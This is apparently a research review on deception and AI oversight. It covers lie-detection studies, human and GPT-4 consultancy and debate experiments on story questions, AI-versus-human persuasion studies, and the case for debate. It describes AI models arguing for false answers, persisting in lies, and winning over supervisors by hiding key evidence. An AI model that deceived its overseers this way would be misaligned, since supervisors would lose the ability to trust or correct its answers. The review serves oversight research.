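In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), Wright, Berry and colleagues tested whether people with "dark" personality traits are better liars. They had 75 people play a group game in which each player made true and false statements and the others judged whether they were true. People with high scores for narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism, the so-called dark triad, were no better than anyone else at lying or at catching liars. People who considered lying more acceptable were better at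 it. The researchers suggested that practice might explain this, since people who don't mind lying presumably do it more often.

They also found, as they had in earlier work, that better liars tended to be better lie detectors. If that is right, an experimenter who needs skilled deceivers could look for them among skilled judges. But the round-robin experiment that identified one unusually transparent liar found no sign of a general ability at both lying and detecting lies. Judges also differ so little in accuracy that a test would have to be very long to identify the skilled ones.

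In *Deceptively simple* (2013), an earlier experiment from the same group, participants reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when they lied than when they told the truth. They also took longer to start speaking, averaging 6.5 seconds for lies and 4.6 seconds for truths. A liar who had prepared and felt no guilt would avoid some of these disadvantages. So would anyone who lied in writing under rules that hide delays, like those in New York.

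The judges in that game were also unusually suspicious. They believed only 47% of statements and, contrary to the usual pattern, judged lies more accurately (57%) than truths (51%). Their overall accuracy was still 54%. How often a lie succeeds can therefore change with the judges' expectations, even if nobody becomes more skilled. Someone who gets away with most lies among trusting strangers might do much worse in an experiment where everybody expects deception.

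Law and colleagues tested whether what the senders said had hidden differences in judges' ability to detect lies. They asked English speakers to judge recordings of people speaking German, which removed the words as evidence, and then ran a similar test with native German speakers as judges. In both groups, the judges' ability varied very little, and the result depended more on the sender. But there were only twelve senders, so a single unusual person could have had a large influence. Levine, Daiku and Masip warn that adding judges makes an experiment's average more stable but can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of senders. The same is true of an oversight experiment with many judges and a few debaters.

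Verigin and colleagues surveyed 194 members of the public about their own lying. Those who rated themselves as good liars said they told more lies per day, more often about unimportant matters, and more often face to face. Their favourite strategies were verbal: mixing the lie with true information, keeping the story clear and simple, and making it plausible.

People's opinions of their own lying aren't reliable evidence of skill, because liars seldom find out how many people saw through them and said nothing. But the strategies they described are sensible, because a simple story built around true details avoids the implausibility and hesitation that made Hartwig and Bond's judges suspicious. Such a story also suits a consultant who has to quote from a real document, as in the ferry example.

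These strategies may be more common in everyday lies than in laboratory lies. Levine's research on the frequency of lying suggests that a few prolific liars tell most lies. An experiment that randomly assigns people to lie gives equal weight to those who lie every day and those who hardly ever lie. If practice improves lying, the typical lie outside the laboratory comes from a better liar than the typical lie inside it. But nobody has shown that prolific liars are more successful, and some may lie often because it has few downsides for them.

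### A deceiver outside the human range

The calculation for a very credible sender cannot be reliably extended to an AI system that is more persuasive than any human. By that calculation, judges would believe 92% of the system's statements if it were three standard deviations above the average, and 103% if it were four, which is impossible.

The obvious fix is to extrapolate using odds instead of percentages, which keeps the rate below 100%. Fitted to the same two points (57% at the average and 80% at two standard deviations above it), this method gives 87% at three standard deviations and 92% at four. The two methods nearly agree within two standard deviations of the average, where almost all the people in the data lie, but they differ by five points at three standard deviations and by more at four. Data on ordinary senders can't show which method is more accurate that far out, or whether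 either is accurate.

There is also no good reason to describe an AI system's ability in human standard deviations. The 11.6-point figure measures how much people in these experiments varied, mostly in face, voice and manner. A system that writes text has no face, and one with a trained voice could sound equally calm whatever it said. An AI system might gain more by choosing better evidence or by adapting to a particular judge, which a person can't do in a one-minute recording. If those abilities vary little among people, or if the experiments didn't involve them, the human spread doesn't show how much they matter.

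Even within the ordinary population, with no superhuman ability involved, people differ enough in how well they lie for it to matter. When judges have only a statement and the impression its sender makes, an average liar succeeds roughly half the time, and one in the most credible few percent succeeds roughly three-quarters of the time.

Beyond that range, it matters which sources of suspicion a deceiver can control. In the 2014 article that Targow reprints, Levine lists several things that can make people stop assuming honesty: a possible motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from someone else. A skilled enough deceiver might eliminate the dishonest manner and the contradictions. But the judge in a consultancy already knows that the consultant may have been told to lie, and charm can't change a document that the judge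 can check. Conflict with known facts is harder to classify, because a consultant who controls which facts the judge sees can avoid many such conflicts without being especially credible.

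## What happened when skilled humans played the deceiver?

In the New York University experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who argued for a false answer as a judge's only adviser fooled the judge 40% of the time. Most of them were competitive debaters. GPT-4, one of the most capable AI models of 2023, fooled the judge 13% of the time in the same role. Michael and colleagues also found that lying was harder against an opponent. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies, where one person advised the judge.

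### How the experiment worked

The researchers needed questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, so they used questions about old science-fiction stories from the QuALITY collection. They kept only those that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. An average story had 27,700 characters, and the experts could quote at most 500 of them per round, or 1.8%. Judges usually started undecided. In 91% of debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments.

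Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the project had hired half of the debate team. Separate leaderboards ranked people as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, so participants could also earn recognition for deceiving judges well.

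The group completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some of them GPT-4 replaced the human experts, but the judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
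| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Only the human debates scored better than −1, which a judge would get by giving up immediately at 50%. Judges in human consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time but would still have scored better by giving up at the start, mainly because each extra round lowered their score. Their confident mistakes also cancelled out most of what they gained by being right. Judges were overconfident in the human debates too, where those who were at least 95% sure at the end were right 88% of the time.

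The ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy is fairly uncertain. The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good. With this number of sessions, the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about twenty points. The two protocols also had different mixes of judges, because the researchers added consultancy only in June. Adjusting for who judged each session left the result barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

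Some losses were not the judge's fault. After each debate, the debaters rated how well the story supported the official answer. They called it a toss-up 10% of the time and preferred the supposedly wrong answer 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%. The ratings also mean that a few of the debaters assigned to deceive had good reason to believe the answer they defended.

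### Humans lied better than GPT-4

Judges were much more accurate when human consultants were honest than when they were dishonest. They were right 74% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. If half the consultancies were honest, judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time.

| Consultant | Judges believed the truth | Judges believed the lie | Difference |
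|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points |

Overall, judges believed the human consultants about 64% of the time and GPT-4 about 44% of the time. The humans' lies were also harder to tell from their truths than GPT-4's were. Even so, judges believed the humans 48 percentage points more often when they were telling the truth than when they were lying, compared with a difference of eight points in ordinary lie-detection experiments.

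The 40% figure comes from roughly 48 dishonest consultancies, so the true rate could easily be from 26% to 54%. The difference between human liars and GPT-4 is better supported than the difference between debate and consultancy. By a rough calculation from the number of sessions, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between human liars and GPT-4 only about one time in a hundred.

GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. It quoted little, and 26% of the material it quoted in consultancies was repeated, compared with 2% for the human consultants. Judges learned to ask it to summarise the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its responses often revealed that it was lying. They recognised when it was lying more reliably than when it was telling the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a botched lie shows the judge which answer is right, while an honest but clumsy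 consultant leaves the judge unsure.

The researchers also suspect that GPT-4's training in helpfulness and honesty made it a worse liar, and they acknowledge that better instructions might have helped it. The 13% therefore measures how well GPT-4 deceived people with the prompts they used, and isn't an upper limit on what the model could have done.

In 2023, human debaters were therefore a harder test than GPT-4. Treating the 40% figure as an estimate of how often GPT-4 could fool a judge would have overestimated the danger. But the researchers meant the debaters to represent later, more powerful systems, and the same figure underestimates the danger from a model that lies better than a student debater.

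Michael and colleagues treat GPT-4 and the human debaters as two points on a scale of skill. When people replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, which suggests that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less so. The evidence for this trend is weak because neither change is statistically significant by itself, and the people differed from GPT-4 in more than skill, since they were also more willing to lie and quoted more of the story.

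### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers read the human sessions in which the judge chose the wrong answer, then labelled the causes of each error. The percentages correspond to about 25 consultancies and 24 debates, and an error could have several causes.

| Cause of the error | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
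| Honest expert didn't use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest expert played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest expert didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

The liars succeeded mostly by controlling what the judge saw, rather than through rhetoric or style. The lie-detection experiments largely miss this kind of control because they measure little except how honest someone seems. A system no more charming than these students could still deceive more people if it were better at choosing what to leave out.

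In one debate, for example, the judge had to decide why a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War* sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the false one was that he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The honest side immediately quoted the arrested Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

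In the consultancy on the same question, a different judge questioned a dishonest consultant for eleven rounds. The judge was suspicious and asked sensible questions, such as what someone defending the other answer would quote. The judge also demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant cooperated cheerfully and volunteered that the police catch the Cubans with weapons, but described this as the capture of the spy's partners and left out the framing. The judge ended up assigning 60% to the false answer and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

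Judges could sometimes overcome a dishonest consultant through persistent questioning. In *Muck Man*, some people become "changelings", with bodies adapted to other planets. The consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers, and quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. Each quotation came with its position in the text, so the judge could see where the phrase broke off and kept asking for the words that followed. These said that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". Another passage described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming one. After nine speeches from the consultant, the judge put 90% on the correct answer, which was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical, and expect such questioning to be harder when there is more evidence or the expert is better at concealment.

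In debates, by contrast, the most common problem was that the honest debater argued poorly. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. One honest debater lied about the story and lost after the opponent exposed the lie. The researchers find these errors encouraging, since more skilled debaters should make fewer of them, whereas more skilled consultants should hide evidence better.

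But a more skilled dishonest debater would do better too, as the researchers acknowledge, and the error analysis obscures this because it covers only the debates that the judge got wrong. The table includes blunders by honest debaters who lost but leaves out those by dishonest debaters who lost, because these happened in the 130 or so debates that the judge got right, which the researchers didn't label. So we can't use the table to determine which side played worse.

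### Lies that nobody tried

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. If so, the 84% partly reflects poor lying. At least one debater in a random sample of the transcripts did give up. This debater had to argue that the royal family were the only surviving Uxen, an alien people. The opponent pointed out that the planet held auctions of maids, who were also Uxen. The dishonest debater's next speech read "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy", with some emojis. The judge assigned 99% probability to the true answer, and the session counted as a success for debate.

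A more determined liar could have argued that the maids weren't Uxen. The liar's first speech had already hinted that other people lived on the planet, and the judge had asked for proof that the maids were Uxen, which the honest debater's reply didn't really provide. The judge might have believed this lie, or the honest debater might have found a quotation that ruled it out. We can't tell from the transcript, because the debate ended before anyone tried it.

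The same problem arises in every debate that a liar lost. An honest debater's mistake is fairly easy to identify because the overlooked passage is in the story. To identify a dishonest debater's mistake, someone has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have refuted it. Failing to think of a better lie is only weak evidence that none exists.

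Sometimes there may be no good lie. In another debate from the random sample, the question was why a woman could claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted her explanation that small asteroids legally belong to whoever is on them, which was almost word for word the correct answer. The dishonest debater replied that the woman was lying, could find nothing in the story to support this, and lost. A superhuman debater with the same story might have done no better. The experiment doesn't show how many questions are like this one and how many are like the one about the maids.

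The researchers proposed solving this by putting more optimization pressure on the debaters, so that they find any strong dishonest strategies that exist. They thought this might be practical only with AI systems that could debate well.

### Two earlier studies found no benefit

The same research group had already tried simpler debates about QuALITY stories, which hadn't helped judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers from 112 applicants. Each writer read a story and wrote a short argument for an assigned answer, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a $0.10 bonus each time an argument for a correct answer convinced a judge, and $0.50 each time an argument for an incorrect answer did. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were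 correct, though someone who has read the story can usually work it out.

The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the full story. On the largest group of questions, adding quotations raised their accuracy from 68% with the story alone to 73%, but adding arguments as well did not raise it further (72%). Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer that came with a longer argument or more quotations. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

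In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody could reply to them. Ten writers added counterarguments. The judges, the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgment. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

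Unlike the later study, this one also tried to rate how good the lies were. Members of the research team read four of the stories and scored each argument from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a more convincing one. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones. Counterarguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1, respectively. By this measure the dishonest writers argued almost as well as the honest ones, although the method would miss any better lie that the raters also failed to think of.

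The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | One turn | Two turns | New York debates (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 14 freelance writers | 10 freelance writers | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
| Reward for deceiving | Money | Money | Place on a leaderboard |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
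| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | Until the judge stops |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues think three of these differences matter. Judges who could skim the story may have paid little attention to the arguments. They also couldn't ask for clarification. A debater who knows the debate is about to end can lie without fear of a reply, while in the 2023 experiment another round was always possible.

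The results can also both be true because the studies made different comparisons. The earlier studies tested whether arguments help someone who already has some access to the evidence, and found that they don't. In the 2023 experiment, the judge had no other source of information, and the comparison was between hearing two opposing experts and hearing one who may be lying. Supervisors who can inspect part of an AI system's work may be closer to the situation in the earlier studies, where the honest arguments didn't help enough to offset the harm from the dishonest ones.

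*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) treated the first study as only a very slight reason to doubt debate. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, was less optimistic about debates over stories. In her experience, human debaters often couldn't say why they thought a text implied something, which makes it hard to defend even a correct reading. The 2023 result fits Christiano's prediction but doesn't prove it, because the researchers also changed many other things.

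### Are student debaters good liars?

The New York debaters were good at arguing, which is only part of lying well. Competitive debating rewards people for defending an assigned position, answering objections and noticing weaknesses in an opponent's case, all of which are useful to a dishonest debater. But a dishonest consultant has to keep a secret under questioning. Debate competitions offer little practice at this, since the speakers argue about public issues and the audience knows that the organisers assigned the sides.

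Debaters may also come to believe what they argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that randomly assigned experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in it. Neither an hour of hearing arguments from both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate beliefs removed the effect.

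Self-persuasion could make a liar better or worse. A consultant who half believes a false answer may defend it with more conviction and less guilt, but may also underestimate the evidence against it and fail to recognise the most damaging passage as one to avoid. The effect was probably smaller in New York than at a competition, because most of the questions had a definite answer in the text. It could still have mattered for questions about a character's motives or the mood of a story.

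The participants did get some practice at deception. They learned the correct answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. One piece of advice from these meetings was that a dishonest consultant could deny that there was any evidence for the other answer, but that seeming cooperative could also help, especially with a suspicious judge. The consultant who lied about the Cubans did this. But the same people also served as judges, so everyone who learned a trick for lying also learned to watch for it, and someone supervising an AI system might not have that experience.

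The experiment had no comparison group of people without debating experience, so it can't show whether debaters lie better than anyone else. Its statistical checks adjust for differences between judges but not between liars. If skill at arguing has little to do with skill at lying, recruiting from a debate team is much like recruiting at random. A random group of 19 people has only about a 17% chance of including anyone in the top 1% for skill at lying.

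## Do AI systems mislead people better than skilled humans do?

AI systems now change people's political opinions more than champion debaters do, and they talk people into wrong answers more often than paid amateurs do. GPT-4's clumsy lying in 2023 is weak evidence about later systems. But neither comparison directly tests an AI against a skilled human liar, because the debaters were arguing for policies and the humans who lied were amateurs.

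### AI against champion debaters

The largest comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, Hackenburg and colleagues asked online participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

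The AI systems were leading models of 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their human rivals included canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

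| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than some of the world's best debaters did, a larger gap than the 3.6 points between those debaters and random laypeople.

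In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to get participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

An average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was four points below the AI's. (Coached debaters have two estimates each, so these cover 275 people.) The method pulls each person's score towards their group's average, which could hide a single exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three people beat the AI by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance alone could produce about 16 such results in 318 comparisons.

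### Speed and length

The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the AI and the humans, to find out how much it mattered.

First, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Estimated within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

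The researchers then slowed the AI down by making it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error under two points either way.

The researchers think the AI wins by making more factual claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (on a logarithmic scale). But this is a correlation between group averages, and it doesn't explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, which is less than half the slowed AI's number.

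*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories, partially tests this explanation. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterargument made it much less persuasive. So facts seem to matter, but beyond some point more of them may add little.

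This is mildly reassuring for oversight experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues made people type live, without pasting or drafting while they waited for a reply, and acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. The New York debaters could take their time over a speech, and everyone had the same character limit. Under those rules, much of the AI's advantage should disappear, and a good human debater may be a fair substitute for an AI. The limits weren't equally strict, though, since a New York consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn, roughly 250 words, which is close to what the unrestricted AI wrote.

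Participants seemed almost unable to tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought that partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

### Persuasion is not deception

A roofer who talks a homeowner into slate instead of tile is persuading them, but one who says a roof needs replacing while knowing it is sound is deceiving them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them.

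The policy experiments measured persuasion in this sense, even though some of the claims were false. Whether Britain should adopt some policy has no known correct answer, so the persuader had no known truth to hide, and the participants weren't trying to detect lies. A dishonest consultant has a harder job, because the judge suspects a lie and may ask for the passage that would expose it. The New York liars succeeded mostly by controlling which evidence the judge saw, a skill that plays little part in an argument about policy.

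Making many claims might even hurt a liar if someone with access to the document can check them, because one false claim might discredit the rest. If the judge can't check them, they may just make the liar seem well informed. The policy results are therefore good evidence that an AI can be more believable than a skilled human, but they provide little evidence about whether its lies are harder to tell from its truths.

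### Lying in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested deception directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

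The researchers ran a follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared the model with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that appeared in both quizzes.

| Persuader | Quiz takers chose the right answer it argued for | Quiz takers chose the wrong answer it argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
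| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 (shared question types) | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Paid humans (shared question types) | 89.8% | 28.2% |

Both models misled people more often than the paid humans did. When the goal was to persuade people of right answers, only Claude had a statistically significant lead over the humans. Most quiz takers still resisted the lies, including Claude's.

These percentages don't show how many people the persuaders fooled, because some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Lying humans lowered that by 7.8 points and Claude lowered it by 15.1, about twice as much, although Claude's lies "worked" only ten points more often.

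This difference is much smaller when averaged over honest and dishonest persuaders. If half the persuaders are honest, quiz takers choose correctly about 75% of the time with human persuaders and 71% with Claude.

It is harder to tell whether Claude's lies were less detectable or Claude was more credible in general. Claude's advantage over humans was larger for lies than for truths in percentage points, but people already accepted 85% of the humans' truths, which left little room for improvement. Measured in odds, which account for this, the advantage was 1.4 to 1 for truths and 1.5 to 1 for lies. That is roughly what we would expect if Claude were more believable whether it lied or told the truth.

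The human persuaders had a financial motive but no special skill, and their chats averaged 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude. An elite debater would presumably have tried harder and done better. The experiment therefore shows that AI is better at lying than paid amateurs, but its lead over a skilled liar could be smaller or absent.

Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which partly accounted for its advantage. In the policy experiments, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still did better. A confident tone may matter more in a quick quiz than in a long argument about policy, but neither study tested this by changing only the tone.

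Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question. On that trend, it would still have been about four points ahead at the tenth question. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead and declined at a similar rate, while the human persuaders stayed equally persuasive throughout.

For both models, the decline came mainly from questions on which the models were lying. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, about as often as people followed human advice. Otherwise, quiz takers followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time. Some of this difference may exist because people who catch one lie are better at the quiz or more suspicious to begin with, but the same experience with a human persuader did not change how often people followed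 later advice.

### Do people notice when an AI keeps lying?

Newer experiments give less hope that people learn to distrust a lying AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In the first three experiments, the participants were American students and the adviser was GPT-4.5. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

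| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Told the right answer after each conversation? | AI right so far: student gave in | AI wrong so far: student gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as convincing as one that had always been right. This is a problem for oversight, since a supervisor who needs an AI's help with a question often won't find out the answer afterwards. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students gave in to an AI that they had just seen fail four times. (About 40% would have switched by chance, according to the researchers' estimate from the students' stated confidence.)

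Students who received feedback noticed that the AI was unreliable, but they couldn't tell why. When asked whether the always-wrong AI had made mistakes or had followed instructions to mislead them, they rated both explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A supervisor who mistakes sabotage for an honest error might correct the answer and keep using the system.

These participants had less reason to be careful than a real supervisor would. They earned nothing for correct answers, and the instructions warned only that the adviser "may not always be correct". In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people had money at stake and did become harder to fool. Pay could explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

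In conversation, the AI was also somewhat more persuasive when it was right. The third experiment began with four questions on which students had been confident. Without feedback, students who disagreed with the AI gave in 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For other students, who saw only a one-line hint with no argument, true hints worked no better than false ones. So discussing a claim can expose a lie, at least when the listener has some relevant knowledge. Students who weren't confident in their own answer gave in almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

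### Why amateur liars may be poor stand-ins

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared how well GPT-5 and human advisers could talk American adults out of an answer they were confident about. When the adviser's answer was false, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%. When it was true, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time and the humans 65%. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason GPT-5's advantage was larger with false answers. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so this is another comparison with amateurs.

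The human advisers had all answered the questions themselves beforehand, so the researchers could tell roughly who was lying and who was sincerely mistaken. Those who argued for a false answer after choosing the true one succeeded only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for those who had chosen the false answer themselves. These percentages come from small groups, but the same pattern appeared across all the conversations in which adviser and listener disagreed. People seem to be less convincing when they know they are lying, as human deceivers in oversight experiments usually do.

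People also gave up more easily. Human advisers conceded to the listener in 6.4% of conversations, often in their first message, much like the New York debater who asked the judge for a sympathy vote. GPT-4.5 had conceded in about 5% of its conversations, almost always while defending a false answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Its persistence may be partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too. If later models are as persistent as GPT-5, experiments with reluctant humans will underestimate how long an AI keeps up a lie.

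Even when defending the correct answer, the human advisers made false statements, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Experiments with human stand-ins may therefore underestimate an honest AI as well as a dishonest one.

### One conversation or eight weeks

The strongest evidence against alarm comes from a longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 people had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation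 moved it by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive laboratory results haven't led to real-world influence. He also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was, on average, only about as persuasive as people, with large differences between models.

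The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

A supervisor gets little protection from either point. Checking an AI's answer means reading its argument, which is closer to the one open conversation than to the eight weeks of occasional remarks. Fading doesn't help much if the supervisor approves the answer the same afternoon.

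Unlike most of the people in these experiments, supervisors know the AI may be trying to mislead them, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label had little effect. But *Just the Facts* found that a similar warning did not detectably reduce persuasion in conversations about conspiracy theories. The New York judges also knew their consultant might be lying, and human liars still often fooled them.

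## Does an opposing debater cancel the deceiver's skill?

An equally skilled opponent can cancel much of a deceiver's skill, provided the opponent can find the flaw in the lie and the judge can recognise it. Debates don't always meet those conditions. When AI systems replaced human debaters, judges chose the right answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 70% in another, compared with 84% in the New York debates between people.

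### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Debate depends on the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole story, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it.

Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with people. Two debaters could see a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the honest debater says that one spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass. But grass would continue above and below the spot, and the honest debater can point out that the green doesn't. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game.

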